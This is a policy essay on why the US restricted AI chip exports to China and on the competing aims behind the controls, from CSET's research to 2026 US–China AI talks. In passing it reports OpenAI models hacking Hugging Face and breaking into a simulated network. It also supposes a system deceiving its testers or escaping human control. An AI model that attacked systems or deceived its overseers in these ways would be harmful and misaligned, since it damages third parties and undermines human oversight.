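Two of the three notes cite *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), by Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe. Ding and Dafoe asked why governments should treat some goods as strategic and leave others to the market. In one case they described, a country imports something important from a few foreign suppliers. Each company that buys from them gets a good price, but the country risks losing its supply, and no single buyer takes that risk into account. The risk is greatest when customers can't manage with less and other producers can't quickly make more, which economists call low price elasticity of demand and supply.

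Khan first cited Ding and Dafoe's paper to support his assumption that orders lost by Chinese fabs would move to fabs elsewhere. He cited it again to argue that AI chips were the kind of good they had described. Ding and Dafoe had explained why an importing country should worry, and Khan applied their reasoning to exporters.

The third note cites *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), in which Garfinkel and Dafoe considered what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They suggested that in computer security, extra effort spent looking for software flaws may help attackers at first, but that with enough effort on both sides, defenders should find and repair most of the flaws before anyone can use them.

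Khan turned this into a case for controls. He imagined a foreign government starting a large project to find flaws in American and allied software using AI, while depending on the United States and its allies for the chips. They could refuse to supply the chips while funding AI systems to defend their own networks. This would slow the attacker's search for flaws and speed up the defenders' search. The example doesn't require an AI system to escape human control, so Khan was applying catastrophic-risk researchers' theory to an ordinary security problem.

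He came closest to their main concern in a box entitled "An AI Governance Proposal", which proposed that companies report their sales of AI chips so that governments could restrict particular buyers. These included buyers who developed or used AI "unsafely or unethically" in ways that might start a race to the bottom on safety, in which developers skip tests because each expects a rival to finish first. The other ground for refusing chips was military use.

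Khan considered several ways to run the scheme:

- The United States could act alone through the foreign direct product rule, which he thought the simplest and most powerful option.
- The United States, Taiwan and South Korea could control chips as they left the fabs.
- The United States could restrict exports of American chip designs. This would work less well, because Chinese companies could send their own designs to a foundry such as TSMC.

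Twenty-one months before the rule, Khan published a proposal to withhold chips from careless developers, which is part of compute governance as catastrophic-risk researchers understand it. But the proposal takes up one box in a 71-page brief, and Khan gives the safety reason in the same sentence as the military one.

The safety reason was then dropped. Two months later, the commission on AI published a similar reporting plan, but it was aimed at human rights abuses. The October 2022 rule did not test how carefully a buyer developed AI, so a Chinese company with excellent safety practices faced the same presumption of denial as one with none.

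### Compute in catastrophic-risk research before the rule

Catastrophic-risk researchers had noticed the importance of chip factories well before CSET existed. In 2012 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen considered how governments might delay computer simulations of human brains, which some people then expected to be a route to superhuman intelligence. Such simulations would need enormous computing power, and progress in computing depended on a few very expensive fabs, so governments could delay the technology by regulating the fabs. The essay, *Slowing Moore's Law*, contains much of the later chokepoint argument, but it leaves out China and lacks the detailed study of suppliers that would have made it usable as policy.

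For most of the following decade, researchers in this field wrote about compute mainly to predict when powerful AI would arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, and then when a developer could afford it. Lennart Heim did more to connect forecasting with policy. In a series of posts in 2021, he argued that compute was a promising point of control because it was physical and a few companies dominated its supply. By then CSET had already published its map of the chip industry and its proposals for controls.

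The safety field also drew on the security researchers' work. Later papers on compute governance relied on CSET's supply-chain research, and at least one AI safety course has assigned Buchanan's triad paper, though he wrote it for a national-security audience.

BIS cited none of the catastrophic-risk work in the October 2022 rule and did not mention loss of human control among the dangers. Buchanan named the scaling-laws paper and GPT-3 when he explained to ChinaTalk what had persuaded him, and he did not name any of these writers.

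Those sources weren't wholly separate from the safety field. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, had led AI safety research at OpenAI and had also co-written *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The finding that did most to convince Buchanan therefore came partly from people who feared where AI might lead. But the finding was a measurement, and a reader could accept that more computing power makes better systems without sharing any view about whether those systems will be safe. Rich Sutton, whose essay on computation also influenced Buchanan, has dismissed fears of AI taking over.

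### The reasons officials gave

Buchanan was asked whether American chip policy had been about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system as capable as people at most intellectual work. He said that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said officials justified them by talking first about nuclear weapons and "cryptologic modeling" (the mathematics of codes and codebreaking), and only then about very powerful AI.

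The reasons he gave would have been enough to defend the policy, but they may not have been the ones that mattered most to the people who wrote it. Concern about nuclear weapons explains the supercomputer provisions well, but it doesn't fully explain why BIS chose a measure of chip performance that gave full weight to the short numbers used in AI, or why it refused the chips to internet companies. The White House group's belief in the importance of computing power explains those choices better.

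Someone can believe that AI will be powerful without believing that it may escape control. In the interview, Buchanan said his own fear was that the United States would invent the technology and another country would learn to fight with it first. He compared AI to the tank, which Britain and France introduced in the First World War and Germany used to overrun Europe in the Second. He also said he would never advise a country to stake its whole future on superintelligence.

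Khan gave a wider mix of reasons. He wanted both to prevent arms races and to keep China dependent, and he thought denying chips to China's army and to human rights violators would benefit Chinese citizens too. He advised governments not to use the controls for purely economic ends. Matheny's published work suggests he would have seen a case for the policy as a way to prevent catastrophes, but he doesn't appear to have publicly argued for the rule on those grounds.

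BIS had to justify its rule on grounds of national security and foreign policy, and in 2022 a warning about AI taking over would have persuaded few people at the Commerce Department. An official who privately feared such a catastrophe had no reason to mention it in a regulation. The absence of catastrophe from official documents therefore reveals little about private motives, and the documents are better evidence of the argument that persuaded everyone else, which was about Chinese military power.

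### The charge that it was all one network

Journalists began to describe the two groups as parts of a single operation in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a major subject in Washington. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico said this network was pushing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of their agenda, and suggested that this might crowd out other concerns and benefit leading AI companies linked to the network. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the findings for Fortune, called the influence covert and named the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic.

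A week after Politico's article, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared in the capital in recent months. Most had links to effective altruism, and some wanted limits on the development of advanced models.

Horizon, which placed many of the fellows, saw its main role differently, describing it as "more cultural" in an interview with the Chronicle of Philanthropy. It said engineers and government hiring managers had different backgrounds and used different language, so people with shared interests never met. Someone had compared the programme to a dating app. According to the same interview, Open Philanthropy had incubated the fellowship and provided almost $3 million for its 2022 class. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, had been a researcher at CSET.

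Horizon's reply explains why an agency might want the fellows, but it doesn't settle whether they tended to share their funder's priorities. Toner offered a different defence in a 2014 essay, arguing that effective altruism poses a question about how to do good and has no fixed set of answers, so two members can disagree about any policy. She is right, and members have disagreed about chip controls, but a movement whose members disagree can still give most of its AI money to people who are worried about the same thing.

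The criticism doesn't fit the timing of the October 2022 rule. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, and the fellows and new think tanks that worried journalists in 2023 mostly arrived later, so they can't have been responsible. Any case for tracing the chip ban to this network has to rely on CSET, where the evidence is stronger. The same foundation funded CSET, two of its founding leaders had a record of interest in catastrophic risk or effective altruism, and a GovAI affiliate helped write the first detailed strategy.

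Even there, Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have dictated the conclusions of the work it funded. The dependence strategy and *Silicon Twist* both opposed a general ban on selling AI chips to China and recommended something other than the chip ban that Biden approved. Lohn and Musser doubted that compute would stay so important.

The chip industry and its allies later made the same charge. In 2025 Nvidia dismissed the Biden administration's last major chip rule, issued that January, as based on "doomer" science fiction. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, objected to the number of former Biden officials who had gone to Anthropic. Nvidia stood to gain from looser controls, and Sacks was defending chip sales to China, but that does not make the facts about careers untrue. The weakness in their argument is that the published case for the 2022 controls does not depend on believing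 in an AI apocalypse. Someone who thinks AI will never be more than a useful military tool could still want to keep the best chips from the Chinese army.

The claim that the two groups worked apart is therefore false for CSET, which depended on catastrophic-risk funding and employed people from that field. It is more accurate for the government, where the officials whose role in the rule is best documented mostly had security backgrounds. It is most accurate for the public argument. BIS restricted the chips because of what China might do with AI, and the idea of withholding them from unsafe developers did not appear outside Khan's box. Before 2022, the two groups mainly shared the belief that computing power would determine how capable AI became, which was enough for them to recommend controls on the same chips while hoping for different results.

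## A larger lead or a safer technology: what chip controls are for

A single restriction on chips can serve at least three aims:

- to deny a military rival certain uses of AI, such as designing nuclear weapons
- to keep a lead over that rival in AI generally, whatever either country does with it
- to limit dangerous AI wherever anyone builds it, including in the United States

In October 2022, people with any of these aims could support denying China the best chips. BIS justified its rule mainly by citing military uses, but Jake Sullivan had already publicly committed the government to a broader aim.

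### Sullivan's new doctrine

Three weeks before the rule, Sullivan told a technology summit in Washington that three families of technology would matter most over the next decade: computing (including chips and AI), biotechnology and clean energy (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States had to revisit a "longstanding premise" of its export controls. Under a "sliding scale", it had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said it now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as fundamental as advanced logic and memory chips.

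On a sliding scale, the export limit rises as technology improves. When American companies release a new generation of chips, officials let competitors buy an older generation that they previously blocked, so the gap stays about the same. If officials keep the limit fixed, the gap can grow with every new chip. BIS used fixed limits, and its 2023 revision kept the processing limit at 4,800 even though Nvidia had moved from the A100, which scores just above that, to the H100, which scores about 15,800.

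With a sliding scale, officials can also tell when they have done enough. They can't if the lead must be "as large as possible", because selling even an old chip might narrow it slightly. According to The Wire China, Sullivan described the policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. That limits how many technologies the government protects, but not how far ahead it tries to stay in each.

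In the same speech, Sullivan also argued for denying military uses. He said controls imposed on Russia that year had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and that such measures could eventually degrade an adversary's "battlefield capabilities". He did not mention AI accidents or loss of human control. Biden had approved the China controls months earlier, so the speech is better evidence of how the White House understood its policy than of what caused it.

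### Three cases that separate the aims

People who agree about selling chips to China may disagree about other decisions:

| Case | Aim: deny a military rival certain uses | Aim: keep a lead | Aim: limit dangerous AI anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous system trained in the United States | No objection if the rival can't get it | Possibly welcome it | Stop it or make it safe |
| A verified US–China limit on training | Accept it, but keep the chip controls | Refuse it, unless it preserves the lead | Accept it |
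| Chip sales to a neutral country | Sell if the rival's army can't use the chips | Sell if this helps American industry more than its rivals | Sell if the buyer will develop AI safely |

The danger in the first case is no longer hypothetical. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models, that summer. Export controls could not have prevented this, because they don't restrict an American company's use of chips at home. Limiting dangerous AI everywhere therefore requires domestic rules as well.

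Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend against an attack with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The team fought off the attack with an open Chinese model instead. Delangue's company depends on open models, so he had a reason to tell this story, and one incident can't settle whether Chinese progress makes the world safer. But in this case, a larger American lead would not have helped Hugging Face.

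For the second case, suppose the United States and China agree to limit the computing power used to train any one system, and inspectors can verify compliance. If American companies can do training runs ten times as large as Chinese ones, a limit set at the Chinese level would remove that advantage without requiring China to cut back. An official who wants the largest possible lead should reject this deal even if the inspections are perfect. A catastrophic-risk researcher might accept it and offer China more chips in return. Someone concerned only with military uses could also accept the limit but would still want to restrict chips, because an army can use systems trained within the limit.

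In the third case, a data centre in Malaysia wants to buy American chips. If the only worry is the Chinese army, the United States can sell them as long as the army won't get or rent them. If the aim is a larger lead, the decision is harder, because the sale earns money for American companies and may keep Malaysia from buying Chinese chips, but it also gives Chinese AI companies a place to rent computing power. If the aim is safety, officials should ask the same questions of a developer in Malaysia as of one in California.

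The Trump administration faced this case in November 2026, when it extended licence requirements to Malaysia and four other countries. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the restrictions will hurt Chinese companies that train models in overseas data centres. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. The limit on renting to Chinese companies applies regardless of their military ties or safety practices, so it fits the aim of keeping a lead better than it fits the other two aims.

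### Time for safety

A lead might still make AI safer by giving the leader time. If American developers were nine months ahead of Chinese ones and found that a new system deceived its testers, they could pause for the six months needed to fix it and still finish first. With a lead of only two months, they would have to choose between releasing a faulty system and letting a Chinese developer, who may not have solved the problem either, go first. On this argument, anything that lengthens the lead, including chip controls, gives the leader more time to be careful.

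But the lead belongs to a country, while companies decide whether to stop. A company nine months ahead of its Chinese rivals may be only weeks ahead of another American company, and export controls do nothing to widen that smaller gap. Somebody would have to get all the leading American companies to wait. Roytburg reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. That is some evidence that a company can slow down under competition, but nobody can make OpenAI keep the promise.

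Officials may also want time for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI, which is what Buchanan meant when he said a lead in computing power "buys us time". He told ChinaTalk that competition with China had three parts: making the best models, getting the rest of the world to use them, and using them for national security. He accepted that agencies dealing with life and death should move more slowly than a start-up, but his main worry was that they would move too slowly.

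Pausing development to work on safety uses up part of a lead. A six-month pause cuts a nine-month lead to three months. An official whose job is to keep the lead as large as possible therefore has a reason to oppose the pause, even though allowing such a pause was supposed to be the reason for having the lead.

### The race objection

Critics of Sullivan's doctrine argue that trying to get further ahead speeds up the race. Open Philanthropy had worried about this when it funded CSET. If the United States tries to hold China back, Chinese leaders have more reason to spend heavily on chips and AI. Chinese developers who are behind and short of computing power may skip safety tests to save time. American companies can then point to China's efforts as a reason not to slow down.

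The race could also make an agreement harder to reach. China might suspect that a limit on training was another way to keep it behind, and the United States might suspect that China would sign only to catch up.

China already wanted independence in chips before the 2022 controls. The controls may have made it more determined, but they also left it with fewer chips. A developer that is eager to race but lacks the chips to train a large system may be less dangerous than a less eager developer that has them. Any such benefit lasts only as long as the shortage, and the effect would reverse if the controls eventually gave China a stronger chip industry than it would otherwise have had.

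Sullivan gave a different answer on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI. He said the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from becoming a conflict. He thought this could work even after very powerful AI arrived. His answer is more convincing about war than about accidents, because two governments can stay in constant contact and avoid a crisis while developers in both countries cut their safety testing short.

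The United States could also offer to loosen chip controls in exchange for a verified limit on training. Looser controls were among Xi Jinping's top requests at his September 2026 summit with Trump, according to Roytburg. Sullivan, however, told The Wire China in 2025 that strong controls on chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". The Trump administration was willing to bargain over controls, but it did so in trade talks, where a concession on chips might bring lower tariffs or more mineral exports without making AI any safer.

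### Do the controls depend on superintelligence?

The value of a lead depends on what AI will be able to do. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that is far better than people at all intellectual work. In February 2026, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued that critics of chip sales to China were relying on its arrival. The argument has three steps:

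1. Very strict controls make sense if superintelligence is close and only the best American chips can produce it, because a few years' delay for China would then give the United States a permanent advantage.
2. Progress in AI has levelled off, and making models larger no longer brings dramatic improvements.
3. Strict controls therefore shut American companies out of the largest chip market without a good enough reason, and leave it to Chinese chipmakers.

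Sullivan gave some evidence for the first step. He called Trump's decision to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 "nuts". In a January 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, he and Tal Feldman asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. According to Brookings's summary, they thought many decisions about chip controls depended largely on the answer. If AI was accelerating and China was racing, they wanted controls tightened "to the limits of enforceability".

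Results from 2026 contradict the second step. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes an AI proof, released by OpenAI that month, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. These results don't establish that superintelligence is near, but they show that AI had not reached the plateau on which the case for looser controls relied.

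Buchanan denies that the controls depended on assumptions about AGI, which also counts against the first step, and the history mostly supports him. The Brookings article quotes the historian Chris Miller as saying that the real cause of the 2022 controls was the White House's conclusion that advanced chips "would drive progress in artificial intelligence", which is not a claim about superintelligence. The article also places the turn to superintelligence after ChatGPT's release, which came several weeks after the rule. It attributes the 2023 revision to this focus on superintelligence, but a large part of that revision stopped Nvidia from selling the A800, which supporters of the original rule might have wanted anyway.

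Brookings has a better case about how strict the controls should be. Every sale the United States refuses has a cost, and securing a permanent military advantage would justify a much higher cost than preventing a modest improvement in Chinese targeting software. Buchanan's reasons justify some controls on advanced chips, but not making the lead as large as possible at almost any cost. That goal is much easier to defend if one believes in superintelligence.

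The article's other objection applied whether or not AI progress reached a plateau. It pointed out that the Chinese company Zhipu had built GLM-5, a model with coding abilities similar to those of American models, entirely on Chinese chips. If more Chinese companies can do this, the controls will achieve less.

For someone worried about losing control of AI, the approach of superintelligence isn't clearly a reason to want a larger American lead. If nobody knows how to make such a system safe, being ahead only means that an American company builds an unsafe one first.

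### The AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration's last big chip rule, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, extended the controls to most of the world. The Wire China reported that officials rushed it out as they grew more worried that China was getting chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

BIS divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes still faced refusal. Most of the rest could import chips up to a national limit, and companies that met security standards could get more. BIS set the standard limit for 2025 to 2027 at a combined processing score of 790 million per country. For a country buying only H100s, that came to:

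790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

The rule would also have required companies to get a licence before sending most foreign buyers the parameters of a closed AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No developer was known to have used that many at the time.

All three aims could justify parts of the rule. The national limits made it harder for the Chinese army to get chips through a neutral country, and kept most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and allied countries. The security standards would have made dangerous models harder to steal. But the rule didn't limit what an American company could train at home. For that, Biden had issued a separate order in October 2023, which only required developers to tell the government about models above the same threshold and share their safety test results. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

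Nvidia called the diffusion rule a "regulatory morass". The Trump administration repealed it in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, and said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with countries in its middle group. The administration could still have been seeking a lead, because Buchanan's list of what the United States had to win included the world market, and a country that can't buy enough American chips may turn to Huawei. The rule's supporters wanted the United States to lead in computing power at home, while its opponents wanted more of the world to run on American technology.

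The problem the rule was meant to solve remained. Eighteen months after the repeal, the administration brought in its own licence requirements for Malaysia and the four other countries.

### Checking where chips are

Officials could worry less about neutral countries if they knew where the chips went after a sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to have a way to determine this. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods in the draft: inspections of the buyer's premises, statements from companies, and signals from the chips.

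One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted computer in Singapore sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A reply from a chip smuggled to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 25 milliseconds. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or a different machine near Singapore could answer in its place.

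The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it but never put this in writing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced at the end of November that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, which would allow American audits. The announcement makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible, although software that reports a chip's location is not the same as a signal that proves it.

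Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bill and two other chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). By 9 December all three were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The other two bills would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

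Location checks could serve every aim. They would help officials find smuggled chips, and they could let the United States sell more freely to neutral countries. Inspectors checking a limit on training would also need to know both where the chips were and what they were doing, which a location signal doesn't show. They would also have to check American data centres as closely as Chinese ones. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who supports all three bills, wants to tag "any chip that leaves the United States". That would exclude chips that stay in the country, including those used to train the most powerful American systems.

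### Talks with China in 2026

The United States and China began to discuss AI risks while these controls were in force. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that their leaders talked about limits on AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

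At the Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's new name for AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

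Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just proposed a more ambitious sequence to the Security Council. Countries would start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then a global alert system. The United States and China started with something like the last step, a channel for reporting incidents. Such a channel is useful whichever aim a government has, and it requires neither country to give up computing power or let in inspectors. Their agreement on it is therefore little evidence of whether they could agree on a limit.

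Other countries had their own reasons to distrust talk of AI safety. At the same Security Council meeting, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg took as a criticism of American chip controls. Pakistan was not neutral, since it is a founding member of an AI organisation that China launched in July with 29 countries. But such complaints are predictable when one restriction serves several aims, because a government that can't buy chips can't easily tell whether the seller is worried about accidents or competition.

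Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The administration had announced its restrictions on overseas data centres on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, and the leaders still reached an understanding that week. This is evidence against the claim that tighter controls make any agreement on AI impossible. It is much weaker evidence that the two countries could still agree to a verified limit on training, because both would have to accept inspections and the United States would have to give up part of its lead.
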